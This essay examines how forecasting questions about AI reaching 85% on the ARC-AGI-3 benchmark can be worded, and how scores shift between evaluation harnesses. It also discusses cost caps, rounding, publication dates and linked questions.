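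At each step, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours and a list of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model gets no rules and no goal. It has to act to find out what the objects are, what each action does and what completes a level.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that is slower than the baseline earns

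```
credit for a level = (human baseline / actions used)²
```

A total of 100% means that the model completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 85% of the games. A model that completed every level would score 85% if it always took 8.5% more actions than the baseline, and 50% if it always took 41% more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so 85% is far above the average person's score, as it is on the grid puzzles.

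Models scored close to zero at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

### The same model with two harnesses

OpenAI found 7.8% puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and traced much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

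OpenAI changed both settings, letting the model keep its reasoning between moves and using compaction to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, so the two scores differed in game set as well as harness.

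Chollet replied that ARC Prize would not accept harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but that general settings open to every customer were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private set with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the two features OpenAI had asked for.

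| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Every score in the last column is above 85% and every score in the middle column is below it, so for this model, how a question with that threshold resolves depends only on the harness.

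The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but did not mention the harness. Many reports then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site had made the same comparison, and said the fair one was 62.7% against 7.8%.

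By December, the difference in scores between harnesses was large enough to change which company was ahead. ARC Prize's results table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't state the harness. Faisal reports the Standard scores, and says the two models below from OpenAI and Google scored 100% and 97.5% with a provider adapter.

| Model | Standard | Score in ARC Prize's table |
|---|---|---|
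| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Fable 5.2's 97.72% probably came from an adapter too. The table also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. A resolver who looked only at the table would see several models above 85%, although no model in Faisal's report had passed 85% with the Standard harness.

Teams in the prize contest write their own harnesses. ARC Prize gave its first milestone award to Tufa Labs, whose entry used a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's play. The agents in Frieder's entry save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56%, too low for the ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize, although a commercial model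 had reached 100% outside the contest.

### Reasons for reporting both scores

ARC Prize reports both because it thinks the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness tests models under the same minimal conditions, and the organisers believe a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

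OpenAI objects that neither its training nor its products work like the Standard harness. The human comparison supports OpenAI, since a person playing the games doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. But the adapter carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, and each company designs its own adapter, so a ranking of adapter scores partly reflects differences in their software. As TNW put the objection, an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. TNW also noted that any developer can use the features involved.

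Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with much the same adapter features, so the adapter can't account for most of Astra's 99.9%. A large part of the rise must come from the better model.

More elaborate software can help a weak player much more. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in play, and use it to plan. They reported 95.35% for Sol on the public games. Their scoring was generous because they reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, whereas ARC Prize uses a single run. Still, a question about "85% on ARC-AGI-3" that set no condition on the harness could have resolved YES on this report before Astra existed.

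### A full resolution text

A question about the Standard harness was still open in December 2026, with the best known score 3.8 points below the threshold. Its resolution text could read:

| Matter | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI model score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness before 1 July 2027? |
| Version | ARC-AGI-3, under the scoring rules ARC Prize applies when it publishes the score |
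| Task set | The whole semi-private evaluation set |
| Who measures | ARC Prize runs the test; a page on its website that states the harness decides |
| Kind of system | One AI model, at any reasoning setting, with no added tools |
| Harness | The one ARC Prize labels "Standard" |
| Cost | At most $50,000 for the whole run, at public prices on the day of the run; ARC Prize's first published figure decides |
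| Openness | Anyone can buy access to the model or download it by the deadline; nobody has to publish code |
| Date | ARC Prize publishes the score before 1 July 2027, 00:00 UTC |
| Rounding | The most precise figure ARC Prize publishes by the deadline, with no rounding up |
| Benchmark retired | ARC-AGI-3 still counts and a successor does not |
| Test refused or unfinished | A model without a published score has not passed, and the deadline stays the same |
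| Score withdrawn | A score does not count if ARC Prize withdraws it within 30 days |

If the question didn't name the ARC-AGI version, it would already be settled, since many models had passed 85% on the grid puzzles. The scoring rules are harder to specify. Using the rules in force on the day the question opens would protect traders from later changes, but outsiders may not have the data to calculate a score under old rules, as happened with the Manifold market on 50% in April 2026. Following the rules as they change keeps the question resolvable, but ARC Prize could then make 85% easier or harder to reach.

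The question uses the semi-private set because anyone could report a result on the public games, including one with favourable reruns, and contest entries, which run on the private games, bring their own harnesses and so couldn't meet the Standard condition. The word "whole" excludes a high score on only the games a model finished, like the 82% that the released o3 got on 37 of 100 puzzles.

Naming ARC Prize as the measurer isn't enough, because the scores its people give can differ from those on its pages. According to TNW, Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, while the published table had 62.7%. The question's text therefore needs to name a deciding page that states the harness. If the writer named the results table, Fable 5.2's 97.72% would seem to settle the question at once.

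Limiting the question to one model without added tools excludes systems like that of Zeng and colleagues, who combined Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to reach 99% on the public games. A question about what people can build with current models should admit such systems. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution off by default and promises to declare any it turns on, so a resolver can check whether a model used them. Allowing any reasoning setting gives a model several chances to reach the threshold, but requiring the highest setting would exclude models such as Opus 5, which ARC Prize, for lack of time, tested on the games only at "high".

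A question can specify the Standard harness, the Provider Adapter, or whichever gives the higher score. The Standard harness suits a comparison between companies. The other two options suit a question about what customers can get from a model, but a question using either would have resolved YES in September. ARC Prize could change the software and keep the name, so a cautious writer would link to the version of the code in use when the question opens.

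Without a cost limit, the answer could depend on how much someone is willing to spend. The familiar $10,000 limit would be too low, because Astra's cheapest Standard run cost about $26,000, and the question would then be largely about prices. A $50,000 limit would allow all of Astra's runs and exclude any that cost about as much as o3-preview's high setting.

A threshold question needs to specify whether a cost cap applies per run or per game, as well as the amount. After testing Opus 4.8, ARC Prize said the run over 55 games had exceeded its $10,000 testing limit and announced a hard maximum per game, but it still presented the 1.5% score as a record. A question that said only "within ARC Prize's cap" would have left the resolver to decide which unit applied. Using the first published cost figure avoids a different dispute, because ARC Prize's later estimates for o3-preview put its low run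 above the cap and then back below it.

The question writer can require published code, as the contest does, or accept a model that nobody outside the company can use, as the Metaculus question apparently did. A middle option is to require that outsiders have access to the model by the deadline. That rule would have excluded o3-preview, which never went on sale, but would allow a commercial model that others can test.

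The date of publication has the advantage that everyone can see it. The date of the run is closer to when the model could do the task, but ARC Prize's results table shows release dates instead, so a resolver would have to ask the organisers. If the question uses the publication date, a score from late June might not appear until July and so miss the deadline. The writer could allow 30 extra days for publication, but the resolver would then need the date of the run.

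Rounding can decide the question when a score is close to the threshold. ARC Prize's announcement gives Astra's best score as 99.9%, its results table has 99.95%, and TNW found 99.99% in OpenAI's launch post. In the same way, an 84.95% in the table could become 85.0% in a headline. Such cases are more likely with ARC-AGI-3 than with the grid puzzles, because a score built from squared ratios can take almost any value.

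ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal, so a replacement may well arrive before this deadline. Keeping the old version is reasonable here because ARC Prize has continued to test models on retired versions. Its table includes ARC-AGI-1 scores for models from November 2026, more than a year and a half after ARC-AGI-2 replaced it.

ARC Prize doesn't test every model. Its table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which both scored above 92% on ARC-AGI-2. If a privacy dispute like the one over Fable 5 kept the strongest model from being tested, the question as written would resolve NO unless another model passed. Cancelling the question in such a case would require traders to agree on which untested model would have passed, though it sounds fairer. The withdrawal clause covers the opposite problem, in which ARC Prize publishes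 a score and later finds it invalid.

Known results test the text as follows:

| Result on ARC-AGI-3 | Score | Answer | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | NO | harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 62.7% | NO | score |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Standard | 81.2% | NO | score |
| Zeng and colleagues' system, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% | NO | set, measurer, harness, added tools |
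| Tufa Labs, contest winner | 72.56% | NO | score, set, harness |

If every test case resolves NO, the question may contain a condition that nothing can meet. Removing the harness condition turns Astra's 99.9% into a YES, so the other conditions can be met together. The writer should also try an invented case, such as a Standard score of 86% at $30,000, published on 20 June 2027 for a model already on sale. That case resolves YES, but would resolve NO if the score were published on 3 July.

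### The price of precision

Each condition prevents a dispute, but it also lowers the probability and changes what the probability means. Suppose a forecaster is considering a similar text for a new benchmark, and makes each estimate below on the assumption that the conditions above it hold:

```
some AI system can reach 85%                   0.90
it can do so with a Standard harness           0.70
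the run fits under the cost cap                0.90
anyone can buy or download the model           0.95
ARC Prize tests it and publishes in time       0.90

----
all five together                              0.48
```

A reader who sees 48% beside a short title may think the forecaster doubts that AI can do it, even though the forecaster is 90% sure that a system can.

If the question leaves out the conditions, traders have to guess what the resolver will accept. The price then mixes that guess with their view of AI, so it is no cleaner a measure of ability. The conditions account for only part of the gap between what the question measures and what people want to know. ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended, with fixed mechanics, and says they don't represent the complexity of the real world, so even an undisputed 100% wouldn't close that gap.

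Some conditions reduce a question's relevance far less than others. Naming a deciding page or a rounding rule hardly changes the event being forecast, and waiting for publication usually delays the answer by a month at most, but conditions on cost and openness do change the event. A writer can therefore be strict about administrative details in every question, but should add a limit on cost, openness or harness only if it is part of what people want to know. Those limits also belong in the title, where casual readers will see them.

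### Asking several linked questions

A writer who can't choose can ask several questions with the same deadline, each adding one restriction to the one before. For 85% on a hidden set of either grid version, the answers would have been:

| Condition | By the end of 2024 | By the end of 2025 | By 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any system at any cost | YES | YES | YES |
| The run also costs at most $10,000 | NO | YES | YES |
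| The system is also open source and runs offline | NO | NO | YES |

No single row gives as much information as the three together.

The forecasts also become easier to interpret. Any result that satisfies a stricter question satisfies the looser one too, so the stricter question can't have a higher probability. Dividing its probability by the looser question's gives the chance that the stricter question resolves YES if the looser one does. If traders give an 80% chance to a score of 85% with either harness and a 50% chance to that score with the Standard harness, the result is 62.5%.

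Linked questions divide traders' attention, and a thinly traded market can have an uninformative price. They also count one misjudgment several times. A forecaster who gives 30% to each of three questions that all resolve YES gets a Brier score of 0.49 on every one, although the only mistake may have been to underestimate the speed of progress. A platform can reduce this effect by giving the group the weight of a single question in its rankings. Two or three questions are probably enough, differing only in conditions that people care about, such as cost or harness, and sharing the same date, source and rounding rule.
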